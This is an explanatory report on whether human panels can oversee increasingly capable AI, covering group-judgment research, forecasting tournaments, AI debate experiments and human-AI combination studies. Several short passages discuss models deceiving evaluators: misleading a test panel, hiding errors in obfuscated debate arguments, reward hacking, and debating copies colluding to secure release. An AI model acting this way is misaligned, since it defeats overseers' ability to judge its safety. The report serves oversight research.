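*Task structure as a boundary condition for collective intelligence*, a 2022 review of 21 experiments by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, examined whether groups that do well on one task also do well on others. It found that they do across well-structured tasks, which have verifiable answers and a known way to reach them, but not across ill-structured ones. An agency therefore can't assume that the panel that does best on logic puzzles will also be best at judging whether a model is safe. Hu and colleagues cite the review in support of their own result, although it answers a slightly different question.

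### More expertise

We can learn little about expert knowledge from laboratory tasks, because experimenters choose tasks that people can do with minimal training. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing complex tasks* (2023) reports an experiment that did train its participants. Pairs improved with practice, but in most situations they did no better than individuals. People who had trained alone lost more speed and efficiency by switching to pairs than they gained from having a partner, even an expert one. On the most complex tasks, though, adding a well-trained expert made the pair more accurate.

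This is nearly the opposite of the room-assignment result, where complexity made groups faster but didn't make their solutions better than the best individual's. It is also the more encouraging result for overseers, because a slow, accurate review is usually more useful than a quick one. It suggests that adding a second cybersecurity specialist would improve a review of a model's hacking ability more than adding a second generalist would.

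### Questions about the distant future

Expertise is harder to assess when the answer won't be known for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute studied such questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialised in risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They gave probabilities for near-term events and for disasters as late as 2100, exchanged arguments, and could revise their forecasts. Some rewards went to those who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. Because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, the organisers wanted to know whether these skills were early signs of reliable forecasting.

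The experts and superforecasters ended far apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

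Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views once there is little risk of an embarrassing score. They report in support that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. That is reasonable evidence about the worried participants, but the sceptics didn't change their views either. Also, a person who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable should make alarming forecasts only for later dates.

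Participants who commented on the announcement had more practical explanations. Discussion took place in written threads, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another wanted video calls. One reader noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Small groups that met in person might have done better. But *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI developments than about AI risk. The format can't easily explain that difference, unless participants had agreed about those developments from the start.

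That agreement also makes the dispute harder to settle. If people who fear AI expect the same events by 2030 as people who don't, those events won't show which group is right about 2100.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes large errors in the forecasts about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would score on three tests.

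| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The two camps' errors were correlated, so averaging their olympiad forecasts would have given about 5 percent, and the outcome would have been almost as surprising.

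The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and carbon capture. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about carbon capture, where they expected companies to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better record on AI therefore doesn't show that experts are generally better forecasters.

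The median forecast was still about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the first rule, but it didn't beat the second. These rules do well partly because most things change slowly, so they would be a poor guide to a sudden jump in what AI can do. An agency should nevertheless compare any forecasting panel's accuracy with a trend line's before paying for the panel.

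Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. An agency therefore can't settle the dispute about AI by siding with whoever has the better short-term record.

Very small probability estimates may mean little. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, which seems likely, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the camps. Averaging more people's answers won't remove an error caused by the question's wording. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable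 forecasts of very unlikely events.

### Where five oversight tasks fall

No experiment has compared groups with individuals on the main tasks of AI oversight. The placements below are inferences from research on other tasks, and a specialist might reasonably change some of them.

| Task | Interdependent parts | Can people check the answer? | Time until the outcome | Expert knowledge | Likely gain from a group |
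|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a software flaw | Many | Yes, once someone finds one | None | High | Large |
| Auditing a developer's safety report | Many | Partly | Up to months | High | Moderate |
| Forecasting misuse over six months | Some | Only afterwards | Months | Moderate | Moderate, mostly from averaging |
| Judging a model's motives | Many | Hardly | Unknown | Very high | Small, perhaps negative |
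| Deciding whether to pause development | Very many | No | Years or decades | High, in several fields | Small for the decision as a whole |

Groups are well suited to finding software flaws because a member who finds one can prove it to the others with a working attack. But no member can show the others that a large program has no flaws. Suppose half of all systems have a serious flaw, and each of five people searching independently has a 30 percent chance of finding it. If all five find nothing, the chance that the system has a serious flaw is still about 14 percent. An agency should therefore trust such a group more when it reports a flaw than when it declares a system safe.

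Auditors can demonstrate some of the faults in a safety report, but not what the developer left out. An auditor who notices that a staff survey was too small to support its conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's, can explain this to colleagues in a minute. Forecasters of misuse can't prove their answers in advance, but they can build a track record, as the Good Judgment Project's volunteers did. Groups of forecasters should gain mainly from averaging independent estimates and giving more weight to people with good records. These gains will be smaller for kinds of attack that nobody has seen before.

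The third premise is weakest when a panel is judging a model's motives. A model that recognises a test can mislead the whole panel at once, which leaves its members like the five people who can only vote. A larger panel could then be more confidently wrong. Making the answer checkable would help more than adding members. One attempt at this is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them.

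Officials could make a decision about a pause easier by splitting it into smaller questions, such as whether inspectors could detect a company that cheated and how soon hospitals could secure their computers. Groups would do better on some of these than on the whole decision. But if a conclusion depends on five independent answers, each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 percent. Officials would also still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is without a pause, and hardly anyone changed their mind on that kind of question after being paid to argue about it for four months.

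## Whether human groups can judge AI systems more capable than they are

The fourth premise is that people whose judgment has improved will stay competent as AI improves. For an overseer, much of that competence is the ability to tell whether a more capable system's claims are true. For example, officials may read a model's report that an experiment came out as expected but be unable to redo the work. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than their supervisors, and researchers have tested a few methods for it on ordinary people.

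### Checking instead of solving

People can sometimes check an answer they could never have produced. For example, they can check the prime factors of a very large number by multiplying them together. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), researchers working on scalable oversight generally assume that the questions have a structure that lets an AI certify its answers in a similar way. But nobody has such a simple way to check a claim that a model will behave well after release.

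Debate is an attempt to make such claims checkable. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described it as a game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true things.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping its opponent.

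"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point in the argument, rather than compare every destination.

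A mathematical example shows why this could work even when the judge is much less capable than the systems. Suppose one system claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, which is too many. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opposing system points to that half. The first system then has to split that half, and the process repeats. After about 20 splits, the dispute is down to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

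Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle problems in the class P without help, and problems in NP if someone supplies a solution to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

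For ordinary arguments, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. One reason to doubt it is the problem of "obfuscated arguments", described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which a dishonest debater buries an error so well that the opponent can't find it. If the opponent knows only that one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of directing the judge to the right step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a version of debate meant to remove this advantage, which breaks a hard problem into simpler ones (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence affects what people conclude from it, so a debater can also mislead without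 lying.

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI, since systems that win by being honest should learn honesty. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that, on mathematics problems with an AI model as the judge, debate training led to less gaming of the judge than training a single model directly on the judge's scores. Overseers could also simply have two systems argue about a claim before deciding whether to believe it.

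### People against a stronger model

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether debate helps people. Its experiments on people had 507 participants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten subjects such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

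Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Non-expert participants said which statement they believed, read one debate, and answered again. Another group instead questioned a single copy of the model, which the researchers had assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that questioning a single copy is closer to how people often use AI, when they decide whether to accept one model's answer.

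Carro and colleagues first asked people about the general subject, such as whether anyone has ever built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. They aimed for about equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs in each experiment, and dropped people at random from whichever side was larger where necessary. This let them see whether debate corrected people who had been wrong, misled people who had been right, or did both. The numbers were nearly equal in the debate group (47 and 45) but less so in the single-adviser group (48 and 32).

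| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The debate group began below 50 percent because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief, and people who held that belief chose the true statement only 20 percent of the time. The rise in accuracy alone could be misleading, because anything that made these people doubt themselves and guess would have moved them towards 50 percent. But after reading a debate, about a third of those who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with about a tenth of those who had been right. With the single adviser, people switched in both directions about equally often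 but still became much more confident.

Although accuracy improved, the experiment doesn't clearly show that people who read a debate do better than chance. Their final accuracy was 57.6 percent, but with only 92 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 68 percent. Those who began with the wrong general belief were still right only 44 percent of the time after reading the debate.

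Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions that the debates hadn't covered. People answered those correctly 58 percent of the time, almost the same as on the debated questions, but this result too could be due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025 and is well behind the best current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment therefore shows what people could do against a system that knew far more than they did about fusion and molecules, but not what they could do against the systems regulators now have to assess. The questions were also simpler than a regulator's, because they depended on single facts rather than long chains of reasoning. No outside expert had checked the statements.

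### Voting and discussion

To find out whether groups would do better, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the debate readers into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. The groups never met. The researchers combined the members' votes, either equally or with more weight for confident members. Equal voting was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. The accuracy of weighted voting rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest that any human group reached.

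Most of this 19-point gain came from the debate, because the "before" and "after" figures are both group votes. In the three experiments these people came from, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after reading a debate. Voting therefore seems to have added about four points, and weighting votes by confidence about three more. Those last three points are the difference between 45 and 47 correct groups, which is too small for an agency to base its choice of weighting formula on.

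In another experiment, discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. After reading debates, 127 people joined online chat rooms, where groups of two to four discussed the question for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people instead discussed the question with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, accuracy rose by three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

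Discussion helped in the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, probably because someone in each group knew something useful about the Eiffel Tower. Hardly anyone knows much about mirror-image molecules, and everyone in a chat room had read the same debate, so the members had little to teach one another. A panel reviewing a new AI model could easily have the same problem, unless its members have different expertise or have seen different tests.

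Carro and colleagues tested larger panels, of three or seven members, only with AI judges, and instructed each judge to begin with a right or a wrong general belief. In panels of copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority often gave way to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right. In panels of three, 25.8 percent of minority members with the right belief abandoned the correct answer during discussion, while 17.7 percent of those with the wrong belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent.

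Mixing different models reversed this pattern. In mixed panels of seven, minority members abandoned correct answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong answers 27.8 percent of the time. Requiring panels of identical models to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, and panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three.

People may not behave the same way. The AI judges were instructed to hold their beliefs, which may partly explain why they resisted changing them. The mixed panels also differed in the personalities the researchers assigned to their members. Still, a human panel can protect a correct minority with little effort by recording votes before the discussion and not insisting on consensus.

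### Disputed claims and other formats

Debate also helped on a subject where people had stronger opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them, to judge factual claims about the disease. The AI was GPT-4o, an older model than Claude Opus 4.5. It could cite sources, and participants could question it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 sessions, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over another 448.

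The single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the person was right at first. Only 49 percent of those people still gave the right answer at the end. Overseers need a method that works in this case. Debate had a clear advantage among people with mainstream views, who finished at 71 percent with debate and 56 percent with the adviser. Among sceptics the figures were 69 and 64 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

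People were also too sure of themselves under both methods. Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the halved version of the Brier score, on which lower is better and always saying "50 percent" gets 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after talking to the adviser, worse than it.

Neither experiment on people compared debate with a neutral summary of the evidence, which is a serious gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that when weak AI judges can see everything the debaters can, debate does not do significantly better than asking the judges directly. Some of the gains in the human experiments may likewise have come from learning new facts, which an encyclopedia article might have supplied just as well. However, overseers of a sufficiently advanced system may have nobody they can trust to write that article.

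Some researchers think the adversarial format of debate is a mistake because it rewards persuasion. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a cooperative method. Two AI advisers who disagreed about an expert-level question worked together to find the exact point on which they differed. Either could change its answer, and a weaker AI model then made the final decision. The weaker model was right 62.1 percent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 percent with debate.

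The judge contributed almost nothing to this apparently large improvement. The advisers nearly always ended in agreement, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues counted. The better adviser in each pair was right 64.6 percent of the time without any discussion, so a judge who knew which adviser that was could have done slightly better by copying it. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest, so their method could help an official get good advice from trustworthy systems but offers little protection against a deceptive one.

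*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers more practical guidance, though its judges were also all AI models. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of repeating them.

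A single critique produced nearly all of this benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a review panel could easily copy the procedure by asking an independent system for its strongest objection and having an engineer test that objection.

### As the gap widens

Even if a regulator can judge this year's models, next year's will be more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this matters by having AI models of different abilities oversee one another. They rated the models using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent in games between them.

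Engels and colleagues studied a debate game in which the overseer is the judge. On some sets of questions, judges improved with general ability, while debaters became no better at winning. This is encouraging for efforts to improve judges. But people's general ability does not rise with each new model, so they also studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then helps oversee one stronger still.

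Every link in such a chain has to work, so the whole chain is less reliable than any single link. Engels and colleagues calculated a success rate of 51.7 percent for debate when the final system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer, even with the best number of links. The rate fell further for stronger systems. These figures describe AI models playing a game, so a regulator can't use them to predict when human oversight will fail, but the decline counts against the fourth premise.

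Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters really oppose each other. A regulator who used two copies of a model to debate whether that model was safe could not assume this, because both copies might prefer to be released. Using models from competing developers would make collusion harder but not impossible.

No experiment has measured how human accuracy changes as the AI gets stronger. People's final accuracy was 70 percent against GPT-4o and 58 percent against Claude Opus 4.5, but the two experiments used different questions and people, so the difference doesn't establish a decline. A proper test would give the same questions to similar people every year, with the newest models as debaters. Carro and colleagues paid participants about £17 an hour to read a debate, so this would be a cheap way to check whether the fourth premise is failing.

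### How accurate a release decision has to be

Suppose a review panel has five members who are each right 65 percent of the time, about as often as Carro and colleagues' best groups. If the members judge independently, a majority of them will be right about 76 percent of the time. But people who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes, as critics of the jury theorem would expect.

Suppose 70 percent of debates are clear, and each member judges those correctly 80 percent of the time. The other 30 percent are misleading, and each member judges those correctly only 30 percent of the time. Overall, each member is still right 65 percent of the time.

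| Panel size | Majority correct if members are independent | Majority correct if they share misleading debates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% |
| 5 | 76% | 71% |
| 101 | over 99% | 70% |

In this invented case, the members' errors have a correlation of about 0.23. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges from seven model families, so the nine were worth only about two independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli's figures for people imply a lower correlation, roughly 0.08 to 0.16, but those people were labelling short texts with nobody trying to persuade them. Panel members who all read the same debate probably share more errors.

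Whether 71 percent is accurate enough depends on what the panel is for. If 10 of every 100 submitted models are dangerous, and the panel is equally accurate on dangerous and safe ones, it will catch about 7 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly hold back about 26 of the 90 safe ones. Compared with releasing every model, this would greatly reduce risk, and even a much smaller reduction would usefully complement technical work. Delaying the safe models would be expensive, so an agency might do better to respond to a "no" with more tests than to treat it as final.

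About 4 percent of the models the panel cleared would still be dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model did 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the agency should release a model only when the chance that it was dangerous was below 1 percent. A single panel would need to be right about 92 percent of the time to meet that threshold. Approval from all three of three panels that were each right 71 percent of the time would also be enough, but only if they used unrelated tests whose errors were independent.

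A strategy that relied on panels alone would need accuracy far above 71 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping 20 dangerous models in a row, a panel would need a 99.5 percent chance of catching each one. At 71 percent, its chance of stopping all 20 is about one in 1,000. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators require aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours, and nuclear reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

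Counting only the most confident judgments would not close the gap. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, little more than a quarter of the judges were at least 85 percent sure after a debate, and 75 percent of those judges were right.

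## The objection that AI will outpace any human gain

A review panel that is right 71 percent of the time could improve by recording its members' votes before they talk, bringing in a specialist or ordering a different test. But the panel can make each of these changes only once, while the models it reviews improve every few months. Critics conclude that AI will soon outpace any gain in human judgment, which would defeat the fourth premise.

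Gains in human judgment have so far been modest. In the Good Judgment Project, training and teamwork each improved forecasters' scores by about 10 percent, and a group that already has both can't repeat those gains.

AI has no such obvious limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Engineers can also copy an AI system with everything it has learned, whereas a ministry that loses its best analyst has to train another. They can run many copies at once and let them share what each one learns. Genewein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, argue that these advantages grow with computing power, so the gap between AI and people would widen.

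Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms whole organisations. It would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and work perhaps ten times faster. No improved committee could compete with such a system. They don't claim to know when one will exist, and they accept that progress might level off first. But even today's abilities would become far cheaper. If the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls to a quarter of its level each year, work that costs $1 billion now will cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

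### Forecasting as a test case

Forecasting is a fair test of this objection because it has a clear measure of accuracy, the Brier score, and because superforecasters are among the best human forecasting groups anyone has assembled. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, which asks AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software uses data series to generate half of the questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and similar platforms.

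In October 2025, superforecasters still predicted more accurately than AI models. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports halved Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in November 2026.

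AI seems to have matched superforecasters earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

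Cassi's method weakens the hope that better group procedures will keep people ahead of AI. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. These steps are close to the methods that helped human forecasters. AI developers can also use any discovery about combining judgments, and they can apply it to thousands of questions overnight.

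Still, a test that finds no difference may have too little data to detect one. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would put the system at least as far behind as it was in about 41 percent of such tests. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was only 14 to 16 percent, so they may well have been slightly less accurate than the superforecasters.

The comparison was also indirect. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to estimate how hard each question was and link the two groups through models from the years between. This is like ranking two chess players who have never played each other by their results against other players. The institute acknowledges that the method gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

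Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the forecasting tournament and sells superforecasters' predictions, published a rebuttal titled *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. It also objects that questions such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo have little in common with what decision-makers ask. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the criticism about teamwork is reasonable. However, the benchmark uses the superforecasters' median, which weakens that criticism because the human side already benefits from combining many people's forecasts.

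Another complaint is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, systems competing for the top score receive a recent market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) examined the benchmark in August and found that none of its 527 forecasters had beaten the prices after a correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, about 25 of 500 forecasters with no real advantage would pass a standard 5 percent test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the prices.

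A forecaster who is no more accurate than a market price may still know something the price doesn't reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found almost no such knowledge in AI models, even after two years of progress. Superforecasters added far more, although only one round of human forecasts was available. This matters to regulators because most of their questions have no market price to copy. But according to Bastani and colleagues, models that weren't given prices were improving by 0.036 points a year on market questions, more than twice as fast as models that were. The superforecasters' advantage in original thinking may therefore not last.

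### People and bots on the same questions

A live contest avoids most of these problems. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
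|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won again in the summer, but by only 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Good Judgment had cited these contests as evidence that professionals beat AI "by a large margin". That description was fair for early 2025 but not for either 2026 contest.

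Individually, the best human forecasters were still ahead. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bots did better in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

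Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. AI is also much more convenient, because hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, which would use up much of a 30-day review.

However, overseers often need answers to conditional questions, such as how much a three-month delay would reduce the number of attacks. AI systems did significantly worse on these questions when the institute tested them about a year ago. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them, though they expected it to improve gradually.

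Both humans and AI forecast AI progress poorly. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September. The objection is right, or very nearly right, about short-term questions with clear answers, but AI that matches superforecasters is little help on questions where superforecasters do badly.

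### What a one-off gain is worth

Suppose that a new procedure improved the superforecasters' score by 10 percent, about as much as training helped ordinary volunteers. At the pace that Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025, AI models would make the same gain in about six months:

(10% × 0.081) / 0.016 per year ≈ 0.5 years

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the pace comes from one benchmark over one period. The pace also can't continue for long. A model that started at 0.101 and improved by 0.016 a year would reach zero, or perfect foresight, in a little over six years. Some events are close to coin tosses on any evidence available beforehand, so improvement must slow well before then. This limits how far people can fall behind at forecasting, but not at finding ways to break into computers.

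An ordinary agency has more to gain than superforecasters, who already use most of the known methods. If its officials scored 0.15 and better procedures cut that by 40 percent, to 0.09, the gain would, by the same calculation, equal almost four years of AI progress at the same pace. The agency could make several important decisions about AI in that time, although its officials would still forecast slightly worse than the superforecasters, whom AI has already caught up with.

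### People working with AI

Officials can use AI forecasts even when they can't make better ones themselves. When people using AI do better than people alone, researchers call it human augmentation. Human-AI synergy is harder to achieve, because people using AI must do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Synergy resembles a strong group advantage, in which a group does better than its best member.

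*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average there was augmentation, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone. The difference was 0.64 in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But there was no synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with a *g* of −0.23.

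The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
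| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell when the AI is wrong either, and so overrules it in the wrong cases.

These experiments predate today's AI by several years, so their averages are weak evidence about current systems. The pattern is more worrying than the averages because AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, much of an overseer's work has moved from the first row of the table to the second. The kind of task also matters. Combinations fell short when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as in a release decision, and seemed to do better when people created something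 (0.19), though the second result could be due to chance.

Later work offers a partial remedy. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that people rarely had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. In the typical study, they had a single session of about 30 trials and were never told whether they had been right. In the few studies with this feedback, synergy tended to be higher. The difference was largest when the AI also explained its answers. In that case, *g* was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it.

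The positive figure is uncertain, and none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference. Overseers also get less feedback than a student classifying birds, though an agency could partly make up for this by training reviewers on older models whose flaws are now known.

An agency also can't avoid the problem by adopting a formula for combining human and AI judgments. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) considers yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI both give well-calibrated probabilities. It proves that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into an answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule practically always defers to the same one.

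To see how this can happen, take a rule that follows whoever is more confident, and apply it to 130 invented cases:

- In 90 cases, both say "90 percent yes", and the answer is yes.
- In 20 cases, one says "90 percent yes" and the other says "60 percent no". Each of them is the confident one half the time, and the answer is always no.
- In 20 cases, both say "60 percent no", and the answer is no in 8 of them.

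Both are perfectly calibrated, since each is right 90 percent of the time when 90 percent sure and 60 percent of the time when 60 percent sure. Each is right in 108 cases, or 83 percent, but the rule gets every disagreement wrong and so is right in only 98, or 75 percent. A different rule would do better here but would do worse in other cases. An agency can find a good rule only by learning what mistakes its own people and AI make, which again requires feedback. Peng and colleagues do identify one form of collaboration with a guarantee, in which one party only catches the other's obvious errors.

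### Does an overseer have to keep up?

That exception supports the best reply to the objection, which is that oversight may require a fixed level of competence rather than parity with AI. A chess referee can notice an illegal move without being able to beat the players. An inspector who checks whether a company used more computing power than its permit allows has roughly the same job however capable the company's model is.

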